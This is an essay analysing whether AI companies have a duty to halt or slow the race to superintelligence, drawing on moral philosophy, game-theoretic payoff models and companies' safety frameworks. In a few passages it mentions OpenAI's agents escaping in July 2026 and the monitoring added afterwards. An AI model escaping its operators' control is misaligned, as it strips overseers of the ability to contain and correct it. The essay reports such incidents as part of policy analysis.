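Williams never claimed that the story proves George must refuse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains, though readers often take it that way. He objected that utilitarians treat George as a mere channel for good or bad results, as if it made no difference that the act would be his. The story therefore can't show that building AI is wrong, but it does support an engineer who turns down a job at an AI company and can't say what good refusing will do.

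George's choice is also easier to justify than an AI developer's. He would fill a post that already exists and slow the work down by doing it half-heartedly. A company that enters the AI race adds a competitor. It hires researchers, buys chips and gives its rivals another reason to hurry, and it has to move about as fast as they do to stay at the frontier.

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", accepted that acts should be judged by their results but still found the excuse weaker than it looks. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. When they start to feel guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but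 the villagers go just as hungry.

Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, someone who contributes a tiny amount is still responsible for a fraction of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, contrasts this with an election, where a vote affects who wins only if it is the deciding one.

AI development involves both kinds of case. Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence is a yes-or-no outcome, like an election, and one company's withdrawal may well not change it. But the time left for safety work is a matter of degree, like the beans, so a developer that shortens it by a month has done some harm.

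Glover also listed side effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful, may lower the standing of such work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also spread, just as people abandon a falling currency because others are abandoning it. Glover thought an obscure scientist's refusal might have little effect, but that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large one. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell's position. But Glover conceded that side effects will not always decide the matter, and that on this way of thinking, an act that makes no difference at all is not wrong.

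Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, would not concede even that. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, so if only differences count, neither did anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, reports that this set is the smallest group of acts without which the victim would not have been harmed. Two companies that would each build superintelligence if the other did not are in the same position as the shooters. Each can truthfully say that the danger would exist without it, but that does not excuse the company any more than it excuses either shooter.

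Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine". He discussed a case in which two people who cannot easily communicate each choose A or B. The result is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Parfit thought that someone who knows the other will choose A should also choose A. Each then acts rightly and neither deserves blame, in his view, although together they act wrongly. He warned that it can be "disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do".

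This is the most defensible version of the developers' excuse, but it covers only a developer with good reason to believe that its rivals will race. Parfit imagined a credible joker who falsely told each person that the other would choose A, and he blamed the joker for the bad result. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about how the story of a race with China began, some of its promoters have done what the joker did. Unlike the people in Parfit's example, the heads of AI companies can ask one another what they intend to do.

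The remaining judgement, that someone else would be worse, may be true when a developer starts work but false by the time it finishes. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked from 1935 to 1942 to get research on an atomic bomb under way because he feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and that August the United States dropped two on Japan. A company that builds a powerful AI model to keep it out of worse hands faces the same difficulty, because someone may steal the model or the company may come under new management.

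### Cannot and will not

Developers would have a complete defence if they really could not stop, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In a 2011 article on human nature and political philosophy, the political philosopher David Estlund proposed that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and didn't give up. By this test, selfishness does not make a man unable to share his money, because he could do it if he tried. Estlund argued that even if people were certain never to behave as justice requires, the fault would be theirs and the requirement would still stand.

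By this test, most of what people call unavoidable in the AI race looks like unwillingness. Engineers can stop a training run when their managers tell them to, and Altman said OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026. A chief executive might reply that the board would dismiss anyone who tried to stop for longer. If so, the executive may be unable to stop the company, but the directors could, and the duty passes to them. The directors might in turn point to the investors, but the chain ends with people who could stop and would rather not.

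Other people's unwillingness to act is a different matter from one's own. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund describes two surgeons, Slice and Patch. Their patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch then stitches the wound, and an operation without stitches would make the death agonizing. Both surgeons intend to play golf whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice doesn't cut. It is hard to say what duty either surgeon breaks by golfing, even though the patient dies because they both went.

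The surgeons are in much the same position as two companies that will each race whatever the other does. A company cannot justify racing by its own preference for it, but it can point to its rival's, because stopping may do no good, or may do harm, if the rival carries on. The example omits the possibility that either surgeon could call the other and offer to stay.

### Three duties

Talk of a duty to stop can refer to three separate duties:

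1. To stop alone, whatever rivals do, which is called unilateral restraint.
2. To stop if the others stop, which a developer can promise in advance as a conditional commitment.
3. To work to make it possible for everyone to stop together.

People who deny that a developer has a duty to stop alone can cite Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin, and that no law of nature could require this.

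But Hobbes held that even without a government, people are always obliged to want the laws of nature to take effect, and are obliged to act on them once they have enough security that others will do the same. He thought anyone who has that security and still refuses is seeking war. In the previous chapter he had written that everyone ought to pursue peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it. So Hobbes excused people from stopping alone, but required them to look for a way to stop together and to stop once others reliably would.

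One of the simple games in Grace's 2022 essay gives a similar result without appealing to duty. Two players can each build AI or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The table gives the average result for one player.

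| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

The player does best by copying the rival, which makes this a stag hunt. A player who expects the rival to build has a selfish reason to build too, but loses that reason on learning that the rival will hold back. With the other numbers unchanged, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and if it is above 90%, the player does best by holding back whatever the rival does.

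Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, including the payoffs that make a disaster no worse than losing to the rival. If a disaster is instead ten times worse than losing, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 8%. That is within the 5–10% chance of extinction that Grace says the median researcher in her survey gave. The upper boundary doesn't change, because a rival that builds creates the danger whether or not the player builds too.

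Pessimism about rivals is thus a strong objection to a duty to stop alone, but only a weak one to a duty to stop if others do. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do loses almost nothing if they never stop, because it never has to act on the promise. But the company can evade such a promise by setting terms nobody could meet, for example by insisting that every laboratory on Earth stop first, or by rejecting all evidence that a rival has complied. Hobbes's "sufficient security" allows the same evasion. The promise is harder to evade if the company names the rivals that must stop and the evidence it would accept.

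The duty to make joint stopping possible requires only some chance of success, so it still applies if a pessimist is right to put that chance at 5%. Grace noted that pessimism about a rival can even be a reason for hope. If the United States would agree to limits but holds back for fear of China, China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, and someone could tell the Chinese so. Likewise, if a company says it is waiting for the others, they are well placed to propose a slowdown to it.

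In practice this duty might mean letting outside inspectors in, paying for research on how to verify an agreement, and asking governments to act. Government action would also help with the objection that an agreement between companies is a cartel. The duty probably also means not telling the public, without good grounds, that rivals will never agree. The July 2026 signatories were asking for this kind of work. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, but a company can refuse that demand with a clear conscience more easily than any of the others.

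A developer could use this duty as an excuse too, by calling for coordination in speeches while racing as hard as before. Few people would likewise listen to Glover's chemist if he took the weapons job and then campaigned against weapons research, even if he were sincere. One sign that a developer is sincere is that it gives something up for the sake of an agreement.

### The price of waiting

The best argument against all this is that delay also kills people. Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, starting with medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She meant the list to show that restraint is common, but this example also suggests how much harm restraint can do, although nobody knows whether a vaccine would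 have worked.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in roughly six million more deaths. In a world of about eight billion people, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by roughly 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that an extra year of safety work would remove a noticeable part of it, should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the extra year would achieve nothing should not. The disagreement is mostly about whether more time would make AI safer, and people who want to slow down need to say how they would use that time.

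The dying can also use the argument from consent against delay, because they did not agree to wait for a cure, just as the rest of humanity did not agree to the risk. The usual answer is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. Many people find that convincing, but strict consequentialists do not, and Glover was sceptical of the similar distinction between acts and omissions. People who rely on lack of consent therefore need to defend the distinction between endangering and failing to rescue, or show that waiting would save more people than would die because of it.

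A second objection is that if careful developers hold back, careless ones may take control. The writer Scott Alexander, whose worry Grace reports, feared that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so that reckless ones would win the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone, predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Glover had seen the same danger in disarmament. A state that disarms because it would be good if every state did so may be destroyed if it disarms alone. He thought disarming in this way was noble, but that no one who cares about results could recommend it.

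Grace built a small spreadsheet model to test the objection. In one version, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. The rival has somewhat worse intentions than the player and puts all its effort into speed. The player has an even chance of winning by doing the same, and no chance by working only on safety, but half of any safety work also benefits the rival. With these numbers, the player does best to give up the race and work entirely on safety, because it is better for the rival to win with fairly safe AI than for the player to win with unsafe AI.

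Grace warned that the model probably wasn't very good and that plausible changes to the numbers could reverse the answer. The figure for shared safety work seems the least reliable, since a reckless rival may ignore safety research that would slow it down. Still, the model shows that a developer can't justify racing just because its rival is worse. It also has to consider how much it could improve the rival's safety if it stopped competing.

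If a careful developer's withdrawal would leave the field to careless ones, it has no duty to stop alone, and Amodei has defended building AI partly on such grounds. But this reason would not justify refusing to stop alongside the careless developers, because then nobody would be left to take the lead. A developer that stays in the race for this reason therefore ought to find out whether its rivals would stop too.

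## The view that a careful developer can raise everyone's standards

Most developers who take the danger seriously hold a position between those who expect everyone to race and those who want everyone to stop. They stay in the race, try to show that a careful developer can still compete, and promise full restraint only if their rivals restrain themselves too. Anthropic has developed this position most fully, and OpenAI has written parts of it into its policies. Both companies share Alexander's fear that reckless developers would win if careful ones withdrew. Anthropic also hopes that by staying it can make reckless developers more careful.

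### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" for the hope that a careful developer can raise everyone's standards. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic could lower the risk from the whole industry as well as from its own models. He argued that rivals can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them. He also argued that responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices, and that detailed public risk analyses help society oversee the companies. He stressed that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

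Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because they like one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compared this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to negotiate.

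If the method works as he describes, a safety practice that costs a company money may also win it researchers whom its rivals want, which gives the rivals a selfish reason to copy the practice. But the method can spread a practice only if the recruits and customers it attracts are worth more than it costs. A long halt to training would make a company lose its place at the frontier, and few recruits are worth that loss. So the race to the top should work better for audits and published tests than for limits on speed.

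Amodei is also the only witness to these conversations, and he didn't name X or the companies that copied it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, liked the idea. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, so rivals may overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He still thought the effects were usually good.

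Amodei admitted to "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over other companies' standards, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension, but thought its record vindicated the strategy because the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

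### Two races at once

Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top as well, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate", so he thinks the better practices don't justify a faster race.

The two men disagree mainly about how much good practice can reduce the risks. Amodei believes that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he complains that Amodei merely asserts that excellent operations and moderate caution will also be enough for much more powerful ones. If Amodei is right, companies know how to remove the risk, and each practice that rivals copy removes part of it. But making superintelligence safe may require discoveries that nobody has made yet. In that case the danger would still be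 high even if every company adopted Anthropic's practices, and a faster race would leave researchers less time to make the discoveries.

Mowshowitz also cited a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If second place brings most of the influence, a careful company could settle for it and stop setting the pace. Amodei thinks the effect is weaker for a company that's behind, but nobody has measured by how much. A close second may also speed up the field, because the leader has to keep ahead of it.

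Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Some safety measures cost far more than others. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after its agents' escape adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rich company can afford that and remain competitive. If most safety measures cost about this much, a careful developer can show by example that its rivals could afford them too.

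### What has spread, and why

Published safety frameworks are the best candidate for a practice that one company started and others took up. In such a framework, a developer says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will put in place before building or releasing a model with those abilities. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

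Some of this influence is documented. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, in which its staff record what a model can do and how well the company has protected it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and OpenAI wrote in a footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the next footnote it credited Meta, whose framework had helped it decide which dangers to track. Yudkowsky has a low opinion of Meta, so good ideas evidently also come from companies without the best reputation for safety.

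Law is another explanation for the spread. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and European Union requirements. A company that publishes a framework because the law requires it isn't responding to what recruits think. The reports of April 2025 came before California's law, but a European code of practice for AI companies was already in draft that month (Fortune, 2025).

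Anthropic's example may have helped shape the law, however. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had helped to pass the laws in California and New York and another in Illinois. This may be a more powerful form of the race to the top than the one that works through recruits, because after one company shows that a practice is feasible, legislators impose it on everyone, including companies that would never have copied it.

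A third possibility is that companies learned from the same events. In that essay Amodei was pleased that Anthropic's peers had "come around" to its positions, but he also wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the previous few months. His example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had revealed serious cybersecurity risks. Rivals who saw this evidence might have changed their minds without Anthropic's persuasion.

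The spread of embedded evaluators is just as hard to explain. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, were starting similar work there. Two months is quick, but the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September had recommended similar steps, as Amodei noted, and OpenAI had its own reason to invite outsiders in after its agents escaped in July.

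Companies do copy one another, and the footnotes contain proof of at least one case. It is much less clear how often they did so because of Anthropic's competitive position. Companies that copy a strict rival may also copy it when it becomes less strict, which matters because both Anthropic and OpenAI have written exceptions into their promises.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The second half of the careful developer's position consists of conditional commitments. OpenAI made an unusually bold one in its 2018 Charter. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance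 of success in the next two years".

In most conditional commitments, a developer promises restraint if others show it too. Under this one, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead, which would reduce the number of competitors and give the leader more time. OpenAI also could not use the excuse that someone worse would otherwise win, because the promise applies only when the likely winner is careful.

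The promise is vague on nearly every point a rival might rely on. The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a project is value-aligned, or who estimates its chance of success. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people could argue for years about whether a given system does. The phrase "before we do" is also hard to apply. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI was likely to arrive if progress continued for another year or two. That sounds very much like the trigger, but he was talking about the whole field. OpenAI could reply that it was just as close as Anthropic, or that Anthropic was not the sort of project it had in mind.

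It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. One condition, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group warned that OpenAI had left the promise out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

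Six months later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and did not mention stepping aside. The Charter, including its promise to do so, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so Euronews (2026) went slightly beyond the evidence when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman had also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, and he did not announce that it had dropped this one. He wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Such a pause would be joint and would not require OpenAI to let anyone else win.

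### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

While OpenAI's Charter covers what to do about a careful rival, the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework deals with careless ones. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities, such as helping novices to make biological weapons, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

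The reasoning is that once terrorists can get help from one model, a second model that offers the same help adds little danger. Glover's bandits reasoned similarly about their beans. Several developers might each correctly judge that relaxing their own safeguards made no meaningful difference, and the public would still face several badly protected models instead of one. The last condition would not prevent this, since every developer could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than the worst developer's while all of them weakened their safeguards a great deal. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because it gives governments and customers a chance to object.

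In the same document, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, such as carrying out AI research by itself, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise doesn't mention rivals, but the clause on careless rivals also covers Critical models, so OpenAI could argue for a lower standard there as well. In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still changing the threshold at which it must stop just as its model approached that threshold.

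### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training if safety fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording: the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up with its models. The versions in force in 2025 kept the promise, but in a footnote Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act.

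Anthropic did remove the promise in early 2026, as reported. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic justified the change with much the same argument against pausing alone that it repeated in its June report. It added that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

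The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't guarantee that these will be enough. An agreement would narrow the gap by making safety easier to achieve. Anthropic notes that developers under a common safety regime would no longer have to guard against one another stealing their models.

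The new policy replaced the promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, lists these promises for three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has helped double the pace of AI progress.

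| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
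| A competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The third promise describes a race to the top in which other developers raise the standard and Anthropic follows. The first promise is easier to keep than it may seem, because Anthropic has to give up only a lead it can do without, and the promise lapses when a rival catches up.

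None of the three covers the situation most people worry about, in which several companies are level and one is careless. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, but in April 2026 it revised the policy to say that it might pause in other situations too, and the July version says that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, judged that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" to hold back models, but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently break them later. Some people had taken the old promise very seriously. Beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens but not steer towards them, even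 if he changed his mind.

### Evidence about an agreement

Anthropic's retreat supports the weak version of the pessimists' view, that no developer will slow down alone. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, had promised to do so and then withdrew the promise. But it withdrew the promise before it had become hard to keep. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected competition to make the promise hard to keep, and weaker evidence that competition would have done so.

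In the new clauses, companies promise to be careful if their rivals are careful. A company in a stag hunt would have reason to keep that promise, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make it and then break it. We can't tell from the wording which situation the companies are in, so the useful evidence on whether an agreement would hold will be what they do once a rival has met their conditions.

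Even sincere clauses may achieve nothing on their own. Two companies that had both adopted Anthropic's second promise would each have to stay careful if both already were. If neither were, each could wait for the other without breaking its word, so one would have to go first or both would have to move together. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations of its safety that others can check, which would help a rival decide. But the second promise requires strong evidence about all competitors near the frontier, so a single careless one would release Anthropic from it, and might also allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards.

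Each company can also rewrite its own conditions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, most of them with modest changes, and its board can approve another whenever management proposes one. A company could not alter an agreement with other companies alone, and the others could respond if it tried. The history of these policies is a reason to doubt promises that a company makes to itself, but it doesn't show that companies would break promises to one another. Anthropic seems to draw a similar lesson. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

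## Whether the incentives really force a race

The claim that competition forces developers to race is about incentives, and a simple game with illustrative numbers shows what would have to be true for it to be right. Two developers compete to build superintelligence, and each can be careful or rush. The winner gets 10 units and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, neither gets the prize and each loses L units, whichever of them caused it.

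If both are careful, each wins half the time and there is no risk of disaster. If one rushes, it wins 90% of the time, but the risk is 10%. If both rush, each wins half the time and the risk is 15%. A lone rusher therefore has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of collecting the prize, worth 8.1 units on average, and a 10% chance of losing L. The table gives the average result for one developer.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
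|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 5 | 0.9 − 0.1L |
| **Developer rushes** | 8.1 − 0.1L | 4.25 − 0.15L |

A developer does better by rushing against a careful rival if 8.1 − 0.1L is more than 5, that is, if L is below 31. Against a rival that rushes, it does better by rushing if L is below 67. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if L is below 31 and a stag hunt if L is between 31 and 67. If L is above 67, a developer does better by being careful even if its rival rushes.

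The prize and the odds of winning are the same in all three cases. So two people can agree about how fierce the competition is and still disagree about whether it forces anyone to race, because one thinks a disaster would be worse than the other does.

They can also disagree about how likely it is, and arguments about "the race" are often about a few percentage points of risk. Suppose that L is 40. If a lone rusher runs a 10% risk, rushing against a careful rival brings 4.1 units, less than the 5 from being careful. If the risk is 5%, rushing brings 6.55 and is the better choice.

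The developers may also disagree with each other. If one puts L at 20 and the other puts it at 50, the first will rush whatever the second does. The second would be careful if its rival were, but since its rival is rushing, it rushes too. One optimist is enough to start a race, unless the other developer fears disaster so much that it would rather lose.

### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

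*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Aschenbrenner and Ash with a similar calculation. In its model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI. With probability q it loses control, and everyone loses D in the resulting doom. If its rival holds back, a side can therefore expect (1 − q)W − qD on average from building, so holding back is better if q is greater than W/(W + D).

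The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they also think doom would be at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they are in a stag hunt by their own estimates.

The harm from losing does not appear in the formula because a developer whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. Fear of a rival's victory is the usual reason for racing, but it gives a developer a reason to race only if its rival is racing.

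That result assumes that nobody builds anything if both sides hold back. In the worked example, two careful developers still compete, and one of them loses. If the loser's payoff there is -10 instead of 0, the two thresholds rise from 31 and 67 to 72 and 144. So the fear of losing is a bigger obstacle to an agreement to slow down, such as Amodei's pacing, than to an agreement to stop. A complete halt is a greater sacrifice, but it might be easier to keep once both sides had accepted it.

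A reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as doom would be bad. For someone running an AI project, the reader wrote, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that few government officials think this way, though heads of AI companies might. If they do, their threshold is much nearer 50% than 10%.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that the race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still builds AGI first with probability x. Accelerating against a slower rival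 therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose a country gains more by racing while the other holds back than c, the expected harm to each country from the extra danger. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the gain is smaller than c, they are in a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. For example, suppose being first is worth 10 units more than being second, countries moving at the same speed are equally likely to be first, and a slower country has a 10% chance. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 90%, a gain of 4 units, so joint restraint is stable if c is above 4.

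In this model, however, a country never gains by being careful when its rival accelerates, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. In the worked example, by contrast, a second rusher raises the risk from 10% to 15%. Without that increase, rushing would always be the best response to a rival that rushes, however terrible the disaster. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals rests on an assumption similar to that of Abraham and colleagues. If that assumption is wrong, a developer has more reason to stay careful when its rivals don't than either OpenAI or RAND allows.

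### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of that choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

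Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team won't try to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which holds when s is at most Δ/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity e.

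With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams' skills and the lead stay the same but the enmity drops to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less it is zero. With lower enmity, the second team is less desperate to win, so the leader doesn't have to take as many risks to stay in front.

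The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because the term measures how bad losing would be compared with a disaster. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, even if it hates its rival. The leader can therefore also become safer because its rival fears AI more than before.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied larger numbers of teams and different amounts of information. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and the enmity is 1:

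| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but the opposite can happen when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If µ is 6 and the enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. So adding competitors makes the race safer only if capability counts for much more than haste and the teams keep their progress secret.

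In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. Which situation is more dangerous depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much skill matters to winning.

Embedded evaluators would reveal what happens inside each company, but the model is only a limited argument against them, because the dangerous information in it is about how capable the teams are. Companies in a stag hunt need to know whether their rivals are being careful. An evaluator could report that a company is keeping to its safety commitments without saying how good its next AI model is. Some leakage is probably unavoidable, since a company testing for the most dangerous abilities presumably has an AI model that might have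 them.

The teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could agree to be safer, build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects. Their figures of 50% and 80% are for the case where teams do none of these things.

### Five ways to change the game

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, each of which corresponds to a number in the worked example. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

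| Factor | What it means | What changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is more confident that its rival will be careful | The probability it gives to a careful rival rises |
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth more | 5 rises |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0.9 − 0.1L rises |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | 8.1 − 0.1L falls |
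| Shared downside | Rushing together is worse | 4.25 − 0.15L falls |

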